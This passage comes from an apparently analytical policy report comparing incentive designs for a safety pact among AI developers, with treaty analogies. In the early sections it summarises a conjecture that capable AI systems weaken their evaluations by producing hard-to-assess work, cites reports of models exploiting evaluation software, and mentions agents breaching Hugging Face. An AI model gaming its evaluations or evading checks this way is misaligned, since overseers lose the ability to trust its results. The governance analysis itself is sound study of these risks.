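Suppose a designer wants a program to be both functional and secure, and values the two equally, but tests only whether it works. If *r* and *w* are 1, λ is 0.5, and each quality improves with the square root of the effort spent on it, the model spends 80 of 100 units of effort on making the program work and 20 on security, although 50 on each would be best. If λ is 0.9, it spends about 99 and 1.

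Wang and Huang prove that, in general, a quality outside the evaluation gets less effort than it should, unless it should get none, in which case it gets none. This is because the uncovered qualities have the lowest weights relative to their true importance. If the model gave one of them more than the ideal amount, it would have to give every other quality more as well, which would take more effort than it has.

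They say that no alignment researcher should deny their axioms. But the proof also assumes, beyond those axioms, that the model behaves as if it were maximising the weighted sum. They suggest a way to test this assumption but report no results. They also accept that the neglect is smaller when effort on a covered quality improves an uncovered one, as when careful reasoning makes an answer both more accurate and more coherent.

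Their second result concerns AI systems that use tools, such as a web browser or a payment service. Any two tools can interact in ways that matter, and the number of pairs grows much faster than the number of tools. Ten tools make 45 pairs, and 100 tools make 4,950. Under their assumptions, the share of qualities that evaluation covers shrinks towards zero if spending on it grows more slowly than the square of the number of tools.

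They also conclude that the distortion must keep growing as the evaluation covers fewer qualities, but this does not follow. In their model, an AI system that nobody scores follows the designer's aims perfectly, because only the score pulls it away from them. It is like the builder on a fixed wage, who has no reward for speed to distract from careful work. If the example is extended to 100 equally important qualities, total quality falls 5.1% short of the best possible when the evaluation covers 50 of them, but only 0.5% short when it covers one. For the harm to grow as they describe, the reward on the covered qualities would have to get stronger as coverage shrinks.

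The formal model so far assumes a fixed evaluation. Wang and Huang conjecture that a sufficiently capable AI will spend some of its effort weakening the evaluation by producing work that is harder to assess. They reason that more effort on ordinary work brings diminishing gains, while the gain from weakening the evaluation grows with capability, so at some level of capability the second gain would overtake the first. There might then be a range of capability in which a more capable AI leaves its designer worse off.

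The paper says that its conjecture is unproven. The argument assumes that evaluations cover less of a model's work as the model becomes more capable, which the paper calls plausible but not undeniable. The paper also does not show that the net gain from weakening the evaluation keeps rising once it turns positive. The cases METR reported of models exploiting the evaluation's software make such behaviour easier to believe, but they do not test the conjecture.

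Signatories have reason to care about both levels. If a pact rewards a particular score, each developer has a motive to train its models on that score or something close to it. The models could then neglect unmeasured work, as the developer does. If the conjecture is right, tests that work for this year's models could fail for the next generation even if no developer cheats.

### The share of computing power spent on safety

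A pact could set the share of computing power or budget that each company must spend on safety, instead of measuring results. An auditor could check this using the company's accounts and the records of jobs run in its data centres. The share can include work whose results nobody can count. A company that spends three weeks investigating a strange log file gets credit for the staff and machines it uses, whatever it finds, so the requirement does not pull effort away from such follow-up, as a reward for evaluations might.

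OpenAI made a pledge of this kind in July 2023. It promised to give a new team 20% of the computing power it had secured by then, over four years, to work on controlling AI systems much smarter than people. In May 2024, both leaders of the team resigned and OpenAI dissolved it. One of them, Jan Leike, wrote that the team had at times struggled for computing power. Fortune reported that month, citing unnamed sources, that the team never came close to receiving the promised share and that managers had repeatedly turned down its requests.

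Even an auditor would have had trouble verifying this pledge, because OpenAI had not published what counted towards the 20% or how it would spread the amount over the four years. The 20% was also calculated from a base fixed in 2023. If a company's computing power grows fivefold, 20% of the original amount is only 4% of the new total.

A pact could avoid these problems by defining the share each quarter as a percentage of current use. It would still need a definition of safety work, and a company short of its target could relabel borderline projects, such as training on human feedback, as safety work. The company could also run experiments of little value to meet the target. A target for computing power alone would favour research that uses a lot of it over research that relies on people reading logs, so a share of specialists' time might be a better measure. OpenAI's experience suggests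 that companies break unverified pledges when capability work needs the same machines, but it is weak evidence of how they would behave if outsiders checked the figures every quarter.

### Published reports

Anyone can check whether a company published a safety report before it released a model, but readers usually can't check whether the company left out a bad result or whether anyone acted on the results it included. In *Frontier AI Auditing*, Brundage, Dreksler and colleagues (2026) note that public information rarely includes the exact conditions of an evaluation or shows whether a company softened or withheld negative findings. They do not think more openness alone would solve this, because some of the missing detail is legitimately confidential and takes expertise to interpret.

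A safety report can mislead even if all its numbers are true. Suppose each trick for getting past a model's safeguards has a 1% chance of working on each try. A company that tries each trick once can truthfully report a 1% success rate, but an attacker who tries one a hundred times has a 63% chance of succeeding at least once. Ulurmak and Kurban found that companies use different numbers of attempts, different assumptions about attackers and different ways of judging success, which makes their reports hard to compare. They recommend fixing the number of attempts in advance and reporting exactly which version of a model was tested.

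According to a New York Times report relayed by Duball, company emails show that OpenAI's executives called for faster testing of a model and that the testing went ahead without appropriate security checks. The newspaper also reported that staff had raised security concerns months before OpenAI's agents broke into Hugging Face, and that the company ignored them. Outsiders can miss both facts, because a published summary of test results need not mention them.

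A pact that required reports with fixed contents would remove some of this freedom, but writing them would take up more of the specialists' time.

### Audits passed

An audit can cover more than any other measure here, because an auditor can interview staff and read records that the company would never publish. Brundage and colleagues want auditors to examine the whole organisation, including how managers make safety decisions and how staff use unreleased models. Such an audit could reveal whether managers routinely dismiss warnings.

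How much a company shows by passing a safety audit depends on what the auditor could see. Brundage and colleagues propose four AI Assurance Levels. At the lower levels, auditors rely heavily on information from the company and can mostly judge only a particular system. At the highest, they can rule out serious deception by the company. Level 1 is the best current practice, and level 2, which gives auditors more access and relies less on the company's claims, is a near-term goal for the leading developers. Levels 3 and 4 are not yet feasible. Passing an audit in 2026 can therefore show at most that the auditor found no serious fault while taking much of the company's information on trust.

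Brundage and colleagues warn that auditing could become "a checkbox exercise". This is a case of Goodhart's law, the observation that a measure stops being a good one once people make it a target. They propose several remedies:

- Auditors choose their own metrics and criteria instead of confirming the ones a company has picked, and change the scope of the audit when they find something.
- Auditors protect the criteria against gaming.
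- A conclusion lapses automatically when the facts it depended on change, for instance after a change to the model.
- Standard contracts stop companies from shopping for a lenient auditor. Auditors disclose financial ties and wait before moving to or from a job in the industry.
- An "auditor of auditors", modelled on the US body that oversees accounting firms, can withdraw an auditor's accreditation.

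The first two remedies address diversion. A company that doesn't know which tasks an auditor will examine has less reason to neglect any of them. The last two address auditors who are too lenient, but would do little about work that no auditor examines. If Wang and Huang's conjecture is right, the third remedy is particularly important, because an audit method could lose its value as models become more capable.

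Brundage and colleagues want procedures to be transparent and reproducible wherever feasible, but a company that can reproduce a test can rehearse it. Examination boards publish the syllabus but keep the questions secret, and auditors could do something similar.

An audit is more informative when auditors are free to choose the criteria as they go, but that freedom also makes it harder to tie money to the result. A company that fails can object that it never agreed to the criteria. An arbitrator could confirm that the auditor reached a conclusion, but could not easily confirm that it was right. The more a payment or a launch depends on the audit, the more a company will argue over scope and wording. Desai worries about this pressure when she says that evaluators must be free to stand behind an unwelcome finding.

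These remedies are proposals, and their effect on AI companies is unknown. Several contributors to *Frontier AI Auditing* work at organisations that evaluate models, so they would gain from more demand for audits. However, Desai reports that the American accountants' institute and the company AIUC now offer a joint service that combines an established type of security audit with technical tests of AI agents, repeated every quarter.

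### Has rewarded safety work displaced the rest?

No published study seems to show an AI developer cutting unmeasured safety work because it was rewarded for measured safety work. The evidence for that effect comes from factories, clinics and other settings outside AI.

The best-known complaints about AI developers are that capability work takes priority over safety. OpenAI's safety team was short of machines that other teams wanted, and the newspaper's account of rushed testing describes pressure to move fast. In a lawsuit against OpenAI, California's attorney general, Rob Bonta, alleges that the Hugging Face breach was one of 80 incidents showing a "loss of control", ITPro reports. He blames a culture that puts growth and rapid development ahead of safety. A court has yet to judge these allegations, but even if they are all true, they would be evidence that commercial work crowds out safety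 work, not that evaluations crowd out the follow-up of warning signs.

The lack of a study is weak evidence that the effect is absent. Companies have had little reason to divert effort towards measured safety work, because no pact has rewarded them for it and the first deadlines under the Accord came at the end of 2026. Outsiders have no record of how staff follow up on warning signs, but an evaluator with inside access could start one by noting how many signs staff opened, how long they spent on each and how many they closed without an explanation. Since all six companies face the same deadlines, the evaluator would mostly have to compare each company with its own past.

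## Is a fixed obligation better than a weak reward?

Signatories who want more published evaluations can set no term, require a minimum, or offer a weak or strong reward for each evaluation. A minimum draws effort away from unmeasured work, even though a developer gains nothing by exceeding it. In the two-task example, it has exactly the same effect on that work as a weak reward. The two designs have different effects when specialists can switch tasks very easily, when developers differ, or when the signatories don't know what evaluations cost. The calculations below are this report's own unless the text names a source.

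### When a minimum and a reward do the same thing

In the two-task example, the developer values a unit of either kind of safety work at 4 and does 2.67 units of each without a pact. Suppose the signatories require 4 units of measured work, with a penalty large enough to make the developer comply. The developer still chooses how much unmeasured work to do, and the next unit costs it t₂ + 0.5·t₁, which is now t₂ + 2. That cost reaches 4 at 2 units, so unmeasured work falls from 2.67 units to 2.

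A reward of 1 for each unit of measured work also leads the developer to do 4 measured units and 2 unmeasured ones:

| Terms | Measured work | Unmeasured work | Joint surplus | Developer's gain after payments |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 2.67 | 2.67 | 34.67 | 10.67 |
| Minimum of 4 | 4 | 2 | 34 | 10 |
| Reward of 1 | 4 | 2 | 34 | 14 |
| Reward of 3 | 6.67 | 0.67 | 28.67 | 24.67 |

The cost of unmeasured work depends on how much measured work the developer does, not on why the developer does it. Every minimum above 2.67 is therefore equivalent to a reward of 0.75 times the minimum, minus 2. A minimum of 6.67 would do as much damage as the reward of 3.

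Only the payments differ. The reward pays the developer 4, while the minimum leaves it 0.67 worse off than it would be with no pact, so it might refuse to sign. The others could fix this with a flat payment for joining, which wouldn't change how the developer works.

Weitzman (1974) showed the general result in *Prices vs. Quantities*. If a central authority knows all the costs and benefits of an activity, such as pollution, it gets identical results whether it orders an amount or sets a price. Holmstrom and Milgrom similarly note in a footnote that if the principal can measure a task without error, a reward proportional to output can get the agent to do any amount of it.

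### When specialists can switch freely

The equivalence fails for an agent like Holmstrom and Milgrom's home builder, who minds how many hours he works but not how he divides them between tasks. Suppose a developer willingly does 10 units of safety work and doesn't mind how it divides them. Requiring at least 4 units of measured work leaves 6 for unmeasured work and makes the developer no worse off. Any reward for measured work, however small, leads it to put all 10 units there.

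The difference lies in how steeply marginal cost rises. In the two-task example, each extra unit of measured work raises the marginal cost of measured work by 0.75, after allowing for the unmeasured work that the developer drops. A reward of 1 therefore brings in only 1.33 more units. If the interaction between the tasks were 0.9 instead of 0.5, marginal cost would rise by only 0.19 per unit, and a reward of 0.44 would eliminate unmeasured work. If hours are fully interchangeable, marginal cost does not rise at all, and no reward can produce exactly 4 units, because the developer puts either everything into the rewarded task or nothing extra. Weitzman warns that, for prices in general, the smallest miscalculation brings in far more or far less than the authority wanted when marginal costs are nearly flat.

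This is the best argument for a minimum, but it is weaker for an AI developer, which the market also pays for capability work. If the hours were interchangeable, the developer would meet the minimum of 4 and spend the rest on capability, leaving nothing for follow-up. The minimum would still do better than a reward in one respect, because the developer would do no evaluations if the reward were smaller than the market's pay for capability work, and only evaluations if it were larger. To protect follow-up as well, the signatories would have to combine the minimum with a limit on capability work.

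### When developers differ

Suppose that a pact has three members, which differ only in how much they value a unit of measured work. The one in the original example values it at 4. Another values it at 6, perhaps because it sells to hospitals and banks that ask to see evaluations. The last values it at only 2, perhaps because its evaluations cost more to run. The table gives each developer's measured and unmeasured work, in that order:

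| Value of a measured unit to the developer | No pact | Minimum of 4 | Reward of 1 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 6 | 5.33, 1.33 | 5.33, 1.33 | 6.67, 0.67 |
| 4 | 2.67, 2.67 | 4, 2 | 4, 2 |
| 2 | 0, 4 | 4, 2 | 1.33, 3.33 |

The developer in the top row already does more than the minimum requires, so the minimum doesn't affect it. The reward halves its unmeasured work. The others also pay it 6.67 in total, mostly for evaluations it would have published anyway.

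In the bottom row, the minimum does much more harm than the reward. This developer runs no evaluations of its own accord, but it does more follow-up than the other two. The minimum cuts that follow-up by half, while the reward cuts it by only a sixth.

In general, a reward of 1 displaces two-thirds of a unit of unmeasured work at each developer. A minimum displaces half a unit for every unit of measured work it requires beyond what the developer would have done anyway. It therefore displaces little unmeasured work at developers who already do a lot of the measured work, and more at those who specialise in something else.

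The reward lowers joint surplus by 0.67 at each of the three developers, while the minimum lowers it by nothing at the first, 0.67 at the second and 6 at the third. A pact among developers like the first two would therefore do better with the minimum, and one that included the third would do better with the reward.

The minimum leaves the keenest developer unaffected, which is an advantage only if that developer's follow-up is worth more than the evaluations that would replace it. If the others gained 2 from each unmeasured unit instead of 6, the reward would raise joint surplus by 2 at every developer, while the minimum would raise it by 2 at the second and third developers and leave it unchanged at the first.

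A weak reward can also have no effect. A developer that valued measured work at 1 would run no evaluations until the reward exceeded 1, because even the first would cost it more than it was worth. Holmstrom and Milgrom describe this as a fixed cost of providing incentives. Getting even a little effort from such an agent takes a reward of a certain size, and if the measure is noisy, a reward that large already exposes the agent to some risk. A required minimum can make a reluctant company run evaluations when a weak reward would not, provided that the penalty for missing it is large enough.

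Similarly, Weitzman found that with many producers, a single price leads those with low costs to do more and those with high costs to do less, without the authority having to know which is which. This advantage grows with the number of producers if their costs vary independently. If their costs rise and fall together, the group behaves like one producer and the advantage disappears. Half a dozen AI developers who hire from the same small pool of specialists and buy similar chips probably fall somewhere in between.

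A minimum may not have the same advantage even if the signatories let a company with cheap evaluations run extra ones and sell the credit to other members. *Prices vs. Quantities vs. Tradable Quantities*, which extends Weitzman's comparison, concludes that tradable quantities are never the most efficient instrument if the benefits of the regulated goods are independent of each other. The benefits of different companies' evaluations are probably close to independent, because testing one company's model reveals little about whether another company's model is dangerous.

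### When the signatories don't know the costs

All of these comparisons assume that the signatories know what evaluations cost. Only the developer is likely to know, and even its staff may be unsure how long a new kind of test will take to build. Weitzman's paper is about this problem. The authority sets a price per unit or orders an amount before it learns the true cost, and the rule stands until the authority can revise it. It therefore can't be sure how much work a price will produce or what an ordered amount will cost.

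Weitzman gives the example of an emergency rescue that needs a certain number of aeroplane flights. Ordering airlines to supply them would be inefficient, because some could do it more cheaply than others. But offering a price per flight would be worse, because the number supplied would be uncertain, and too few flights could mean disaster while too many would get in the way.

His main formula measures how much better the price does on average. With *V* for the variance of the authority's error about marginal cost, *c* for how much the cost of the next unit rises with each unit, and *b* for how much its value falls, it is:

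advantage of the price = V·(c − b) / (2c²)

The price is better than the order if cost rises faster than value falls, and worse if cost rises more slowly. The size of the authority's error affects how much the choice matters, but not which method is better.

In the version of the example where the others gain 2 from each unmeasured unit, the best reward is 2. It produces 5.33 units of measured work, as would a minimum of 5.33. Suppose each unit costs the developer either 1 more or 1 less than the signatories expect, with equal probability. Under the reward, the developer does 4 units if costs are high and 6.67 if they are low, whereas under the minimum it does 5.33 in both cases.

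Each extra evaluation is always worth 2 to the others, net of the follow-up it displaces. The reward therefore gives the best result in both cases, and the minimum loses 0.67 on average. The formula gives the same answer with *V* = 1, *c* = 0.75 and *b* = 0.

If the value of the next evaluation fell by 1.5 with each one completed, the minimum would instead be better by 0.67. The choice therefore depends on whether the first few evaluations matter much more than the rest. Checking before release whether a new model can help a novice make a weapon is very valuable the first time, but a fifth check adds much less, so a minimum suits this work. The value of looking for unknown kinds of misbehaviour probably falls more slowly, since nobody knows in advance which test will find something. A reward would suit that search better, if the signatories could agree on what to count.

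Weitzman's footnote on correlated costs and benefits may be even more relevant to AI. If work tends to be most valuable when it is most expensive, a price does badly because the producer cuts back just when the work is most valuable. A more capable model probably needs new tests, which take longer to build and are also the ones people most need. Suppose that, in the example, each evaluation is worth 1 more to the others whenever it costs 1 more, and 1 less whenever it costs 1 less. The minimum of 5.33 is then exactly right in both cases, while the reward loses 0.67.

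Weitzman assumed that the producer delivers exactly the amount ordered. A minimum is slightly more flexible, because a developer that finds evaluations unexpectedly cheap can run more of them. Weitzman also noted that his formula leaves out practical matters. One that favours minimums is that an authority may find it much cheaper to check whether a producer has passed a threshold than to measure output on a continuous scale. Inspectors would struggle to record how much pollution seeps from an open-pit mine into nearby water, but they can easily check whether the mine has installed the required equipment. Similarly, an auditor can more easily confirm that a company ran a named test than decide whether five small evaluations should count as one.

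### Penalties that make a cliff

The earlier pact required 20 evaluations a year, each costing $200,000, with a $5 million penalty for any shortfall. If the count is exact, complying costs $4 million, less than the penalty, so the company complies.

Suppose instead that auditors reject one evaluation in ten, more or less at random. A company that submits 20 has only a 12% chance that all will pass. If it decides to comply, the cheapest plan is to submit 25, which gives it a 97% chance of having at least 20 accepted. That costs $5 million, plus a 3% risk of also having to pay the $5 million penalty, so the company would do better to run no evaluations and just pay the penalty.

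A penalty of $10 million would get the company to comply, but it would then run 26 evaluations, six of them only to insure against the auditors' errors. The specialists who run those six could have spent the time on follow-up. Noise in a reward has no such effect on a company that doesn't mind risk. If auditors reject one evaluation in ten, a reward of $500,000 is worth $450,000 on average.

A cliff also makes cheating more tempting. A company with 19 accepted evaluations gains $5 million from a twentieth, even a fake one, whereas a fake earns $10,000 under the weak reward. The company would have the same reason to pressure an auditor who is undecided about the twentieth.

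The signatories can replace the cliff with a charge for each missing evaluation. If the charge were $250,000 for each evaluation below 20, the company would submit exactly 20, expect two to be rejected, and pay about $500,000. This penalty works like a reward of $250,000 for each evaluation up to 20. Weitzman mentions a similar two-tiered price but leaves it out of his comparison to keep the instruments simple.

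Permission to release a model is harder to adjust gradually than a fine because it is all or nothing. A pact that made release depend on meeting a minimum would create a much bigger cliff than any of these fines. The signatories could reduce it by giving the company time to correct a shortfall, or by permitting a limited release in the meantime.

### Companies that stop at the minimum

In the example, a minimum never lowers measured work, because a developer that already exceeds it carries on as before. This might change if exceeding the minimum no longer improved a developer's reputation. Suppose the developer that values a unit of measured work at 6 does so partly because customers judge it by how many evaluations it runs. Once every signatory can say it complies, customers may stop comparing the numbers. If a unit is then worth only 4 to the developer, its measured work falls from 5.33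 units to the required 4.

With only two tasks, this bunching at the minimum would leave others no worse off on the original values. The developer's unmeasured work would rise from 1.33 units to 2, so others would gain 0.67 units worth 6 each and lose 1.33 units of measured work worth 3 each. But the developer may also spend some of the saved time on capability. In the three-task example, each unit of measured work it drops frees a third of a unit for follow-up and a third for capability work, so others lose 3 and gain only 2, even if capability work does them no harm.

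The signatories could reduce bunching by publishing how much each company did instead of only whether it complied. This would bring back a ranking and its drawbacks.

### Minimums that go out of date

A fixed minimum can become too low or too high as the work changes. If evaluations became cheaper by 1 per unit, the developer in the original example would do 4 units without a pact, so the minimum of 4 would have no effect. If they became more expensive by 1 per unit, the developer would do only 1.33 units without a pact. Forcing it up to 4 would displace 1.33 units of unmeasured work, twice as much as in the original example. A reward of 1 would displace 0.67 units in all three situations.

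A requirement can also lose value as the industry changes. Twenty evaluations a year is ten per model if a company releases two models, but fewer than three per model if it releases eight. Setting the number per release would fix this. Keeping the required tests up to date is harder. A company could fully comply with a list of tests written for models that answer questions and still miss most of what can go wrong when thousands of AI agents work together.

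Somebody therefore has to revise the minimum, and it matters who does. Weitzman considers a case in which a government agency sets prices while a legislature sets quantities. The agency could adapt faster but might give in more easily to special interests. A pact faces a similar choice between a standing committee and a vote of all the signatories. The committee could respond quickly to a new kind of model, but each company would lobby it. In a vote, companies that benefit from an outdated test could block the revision. Rewards also go out of date, since a count of evaluations can lose its meaning, but under an outdated reward companies would at least still adjust their work to changes in cost.

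### A weak minimum on the wrong company

A minimum can also change the behaviour of companies it doesn't apply to. *The Backfiring Effect of Weak AI Safety Regulation* (Laufer, Kleinberg and Heidari, 2025) models a company that builds a general-purpose AI system and a specialist that adapts it for a particular use, such as health care. The builder first chooses how capable and how safe its system will be. The specialist can then improve the system on both counts but cannot make it worse. Each pays for its own improvements, at a cost that rises with the square of their size, and the two share the revenue in fixed proportions. A regulator sets a minimum level of safety for one or both. Neither company can break the rule, but either can walk away, leaving both with nothing.

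An earlier version of the paper by Laufer and colleagues includes a simple case in which safety is the only quality that matters. Each unit of safety in the final product brings in 1 of revenue, and each company's cost is the square of the safety it adds. If they split the revenue equally, the formulas in that version give these results:

| Minimum level of safety | Builder's safety level | Final safety | Builder's gain | Specialist's gain |
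|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 0.25 | 0.5 | 0.188 | 0.188 |
| 0.38 for the specialist only | 0 | 0.38 | 0.190 | 0.046 |
| 0.49 for the specialist only | 0 | 0.49 | 0.245 | 0.005 |
| 0.6 for the specialist only | 0.05 | 0.6 | 0.297 | 0 |
| 0.5 for the builder, 1 for the specialist | 0.5 | 1 | 0.25 | 0.25 |

With no rule, each company adds 0.25. If the specialist alone must reach 0.49, the builder knows that the product will be at least that safe even if it contributes nothing. It therefore spends nothing on safety, keeps half the revenue and is better off than without the rule. The specialist does all the safety work, and the product ends up less safe than it would have been without a rule. Any minimum between 0.375 and 0.5 has this effect, and the lowest minimums in that range reduce safety by almost a quarter.

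A stricter minimum of 0.6 for the specialist raises safety but leaves the specialist with no profit. Minimums for both companies double safety and leave both better off than without a rule. A promise between the companies could not achieve this, because once the builder had done its part, the specialist would gain by doing less than it had promised. Laufer and colleagues compare this to a prisoner's dilemma, in which both sides would be better off cooperating but neither can trust the other to do so. An enforceable minimum solves the problem by committing both companies.

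They prove that some weak minimum for the specialist backfires whenever costs are quadratic and both companies would invest in capability and safety without a rule. In simulations, this still happened when the companies could bargain over how to share the revenue. Under similar conditions, suitable minimums for both companies can make both better off, though possibly not where safety and capability strongly reinforce each other. A minimum for the builder alone never backfires in their model.

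Tsoy finds no such backfiring and says this is partly because Laufer and colleagues do not model competition and bargaining directly. The timing of negotiations may also matter. In Tsoy's model, the companies negotiate fees after the provider has invested in safety, so a provider that skimps has a less valuable system to sell. In Laufer and colleagues' model, the builder's share of revenue is already settled when it invests, so it can cut its spending without losing that share.

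Laufer and colleagues, like Tsoy, treat safety as a single quantity, so their model can't show diversion. They also assume that the specialist cannot make the system less safe, although they cite research in which adapting a model weakened its safeguards.

This result is mildly reassuring for a pact among the largest developers, because these companies build the models. But it is a warning about leaving safety duties to the hospitals, banks and software firms that use them. If those firms had to meet a modest standard, the developers could do less safety work and let their customers make up the difference.

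### Which conditions favour which design

The best choice depends mostly on how much follow-up a developer already does and how quickly it would give that up, which are the two things the signatories find hardest to observe.

| Design | Conditions that favour it | Conditions that count against it |
|---|---|---|
| No term | Developers already do a good deal of both kinds of work, and lost follow-up would cost more than extra evaluations are worth | Some developers do almost no safety work unprompted |
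| Required minimum | A known set of tests is essential and further tests add little; the work is worth most when it is most expensive; auditors can check pass or fail more easily than quantity; specialists switch tasks easily and little else competes for their time | Developers' costs or strengths differ widely; failing by one unit brings a large penalty; nobody updates the requirement |
| Weak reward | Each extra evaluation has a steady value; developers' costs differ or are unknown; the tasks compete only moderately | Specialists switch tasks so easily that a small reward moves them all; developers that run no evaluations need more than a small reward to start |
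| Strong reward | Evaluations make follow-up cheaper, or the developer would do almost no follow-up anyway; faking an evaluation is difficult | The developer does valuable follow-up without being paid for it; the count leaves out much of what matters |

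## What did rivals do when treaties limited only what could be counted?

AI developers have not yet made binding promises to one another, but rival governments often have, usually about something easy to count. They limited battleship tonnage in 1922, missile launchers in 1972, and tariffs in a series of trade agreements since the 1940s. In each case, governments then did more of something the agreement left out. The multitask model predicts this shift, but some of it began before they signed, so the limits caused only part of it.

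### Battleships and cruisers

At the end of the First World War, the United States, Britain and Japan had large programmes of battleships and battlecruisers, together called capital ships. Completing the programmes authorised by January 1919 would have given Britain 43 capital ships, the United States 35 and Japan 22, according to estimates reproduced in Hall's *Britain, America and the Search for Comprehensive Naval Limitation, 1927-1936* (1982). A shared wish to save money was a principal reason for the conference that met in Washington in November 1921, according to Fanning's *Peace and Disarmament* (1995).

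The resulting treaty (UK Foreign Office, 1924) allowed the United States and the British Empire 525,000 tons of capital ships each, Japan 315,000, and France and Italy 175,000 each. It defined a capital ship as any warship, other than an aircraft carrier, of more than 10,000 tons or with guns larger than eight inches. Countries could build as many ships below those limits as they liked. American naval advisers had wanted ratios for the other types of ship too, but according to Naval Gazing (2018), a naval history blog, the dispute over smaller ships grew so heated that the delegates dropped any limit on their number or total tonnage.

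Navies then built cruisers up to the treaty's limits. Hall says the treaty almost entirely determined the design of the heavy cruiser, which had eight-inch guns and weighed close to 10,000 tons. By 1925, Japan's navy department acknowledged that it was building 21 cruisers and destroyers, totalling 82,000 tons, while the United States was building neither, according to the Nelson Evening Mail's *British Cruiser Programme* (1925). Other powers followed Japan. Talks in Geneva in the summer of 1927 failed to agree on limits, and by 1929 Britain and the United States were, in Hall's judgement, on the brink of a cruiser race.

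However, navies had wanted more cruisers before the treaty. The U.S. Naval Institute's *Treaty Cruisers* (1931) describes the United States, France, Italy and others as building fast light cruisers with six-inch guns before the conference. Even the 10,000-ton limit came from an existing class of British cruiser, the Hawkins. The treaty therefore explains the size of the new cruisers much better than why navies wanted them.

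The cruiser race was also much smaller than the race it replaced. Japan's 21 ships together weighed less than two and a half battleships of 35,000 tons, the largest the treaty allowed. Much of the effort that the treaty freed left naval building altogether. Hall describes orders in the 1920s as too few to sustain the private British yards that specialised in warships, so some closed and others turned to merchant ships.

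The delegates did anticipate one substitute, the aircraft carrier. They expected carriers to outgrow the cruiser limits, so they set separate totals of 135,000 tons each for the United States and Britain and 81,000 for Japan. They also capped carriers' guns to stop countries from building battleships with flight decks and classifying them as carriers. Carriers still became more important during the 1920s and 1930s, largely because aircraft improved, but the treaty limited their total tonnage while it lasted.

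### Closing the gap in 1930

The London Naval Treaty of 1930 extended the limits to cruisers, destroyers and submarines. It set the maximum total tonnages each country could have at the end of 1936, and divided cruisers into two groups by whether their guns were larger than 6.1 inches. For the next four years, Britain and the United States kept their fleets of these smaller ships at almost exactly their pre-treaty size, well below what the treaty allowed.

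Neither country built up to the London limits, and Hall gives several reasons besides the treaty: governments were short of money, did not expect a war, and saw little point in building up to limits that the next conference might lower. Even so, he believes that without the treaty both countries would have built cruiser fleets well above those limits. For these two rivals, the treaty is a reasonably good example of governments widening a narrow limit in time.

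It worked much less well for Japan. By 1930, Japan already had more than 60% of the British or American numbers in several classes of ship, so applying the Washington ratio would have forced it to cut its fleet. The ships it had built while their numbers were unlimited became the starting point for negotiating limits. Japan secured a ratio of about 70% for its smaller ships taken together, and equality in submarines, then built up to the new limits. Its navy had also declared some earlier cruisers at 10,000 tons when they reportedly displaced about 3,000 tons more.

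France and Italy could not agree on a ratio between their fleets, and they built smaller ships beyond the proportions that applied to their battleships. To deal with this, the London treaty had an escalator clause that let signatories exceed their limits if an outsider built too much. Britain did not use it for fear of upsetting the balance with Japan and the United States. The treaty system ended in 1936. Hall concludes that its breakdown showed how vulnerable arms limits are when they leave out some countries and technologies.

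### Missile launchers and warheads

The United States and the Soviet Union began the Strategic Arms Limitation Talks (SALT) in November 1969. On 26 May 1972, they signed a five-year Interim Agreement that froze launchers, the silos and submarine tubes that fire long-range nuclear missiles. *SALT I* (1972) barred both sides from starting to build more fixed land-based launchers after 1 July 1972. It also limited each side's submarine launchers to those already operating or under construction, apart from replacements for older missiles.

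Neither side promised to limit warheads. The United States was already fitting missiles with MIRVs, multiple warheads that separate and head for different targets. *Special SALT BriefNotes* (1972), an American briefing paper from the month of the signing, predicted that the programme would increase the number of warheads on Minuteman, the main American land-based missile force, from about 1,100 to about 2,100.

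The freeze did not cause this increase. Atomic Archive's *Strategic Arms Limitation Treaty I* notes that the United States had added no missiles since 1967, when it had 1,054 on land and 656 on submarines. It successfully tested MIRVs while the opening of the talks slipped from autumn 1968 to late 1969. If anything, the increase may have helped bring about the freeze. The briefing paper says the United States had no plans for more land-based launchers, so it gave up little by accepting a freeze that stopped the Soviet Union from adding more. American officials wrote the paper to defend the deal and may have understated what the United States gave up. But they also admitted that the Soviet Union might not have intended to add launchers anyway.

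The Soviet case is less clear. According to the reference article *SALT Treaties*, the United States was about five years ahead with MIRVs, so most of the Soviet shift came after the freeze. The Soviet Union could then add warheads but not launchers, which gave it a stronger reason to fit MIRVs, but it would probably have fitted them anyway because the United States had.

The same article concludes that the growth in warheads seriously undercut the value of the agreements. Negotiators tried to address this, and by 13 November 1975 the joint draft of a second treaty included a separate limit on MIRVs, though they had not settled how to verify it (Gerald R. Ford Presidential Library, *SALT Two Joint Draft Text*, 1975). Satellites could count silos but not the warheads under a missile's nose cone. The SALT II treaty of 1979 therefore counted every missile of a type that its owner had tested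 with MIRVs as if it carried them. This made missiles with MIRVs countable, but sometimes overstated their number. The United States never ratified the treaty, and by 1979 both countries already had missiles with several warheads.

### Tariffs and other trade barriers

In trade agreements, governments bind their tariffs, meaning they promise not to raise them above a stated rate. They can still hinder imports with measures such as quotas, product standards, or antidumping duties, which are extra charges on goods that a foreign company sells at an unfairly low price. In 1988, the economist Jagdish Bhagwati proposed a "Law of Constant Protection", under which governments aim for a certain overall level of protection and replace the tariffs they give up with other barriers.

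Copeland (1990), in *Strategic Interaction among Nations*, modelled the problem in two stages. Governments first agree on and commit to the level of a negotiable trade barrier, such as a tariff. Each then sets a second barrier on its own. Because governments can foresee these later choices, they set the first barrier partly to influence them.

Some invented numbers show how this works. Each of two countries gains 4 from each unit of either barrier, and each unit costs the other country 3. A country's own cost is half the sum of the squares of the two barriers plus 0.5 times their product, as in the earlier example of the developer's work. If *t* is the tariff, the country chooses 4 − 0.5·*t* units of the other barrier, so it replaces half of any tariff it gives up. The last column shows what a country gains from its own barriers minus the harm they do to the other country:

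| What the countries agree on | Tariff | Other barrier | Harm to the other country | Net result per country |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Nothing | 2.67 | 2.67 | 16 | −5.33 |
| The best tariff, leaving the other barrier free | 0.67 | 3.67 | 13 | −3.83 |
| The best level of both | 0.67 | 0.67 | 4 | 0.67 |

The tariff agreement achieves only a quarter of the possible gain. Copeland concludes more generally that negotiations push governments towards less efficient forms of protection but still raise welfare, as long as governments use the negotiable barrier and the two barriers are not perfect substitutes. If they were perfect substitutes, each country would replace every unit of tariff it gave up with the other barrier, and the agreement would achieve nothing.

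The best agreement can also leave some tariffs in place. If each unit of the other barrier cost the other country 4 instead of 3, the best tariff would be 1.33, and abolishing tariffs would leave both countries exactly as badly off as having no agreement.

In Anderson and Schmitt's model (*Non-Tariff Barriers and Trade Liberalization*, 2000), governments turn to quotas after they agree on tariffs, and to antidumping duties after they agree to remove quotas. Widening an agreement once may therefore just lead governments to switch to the next barrier, although each new barrier could still be a poorer substitute than the last.

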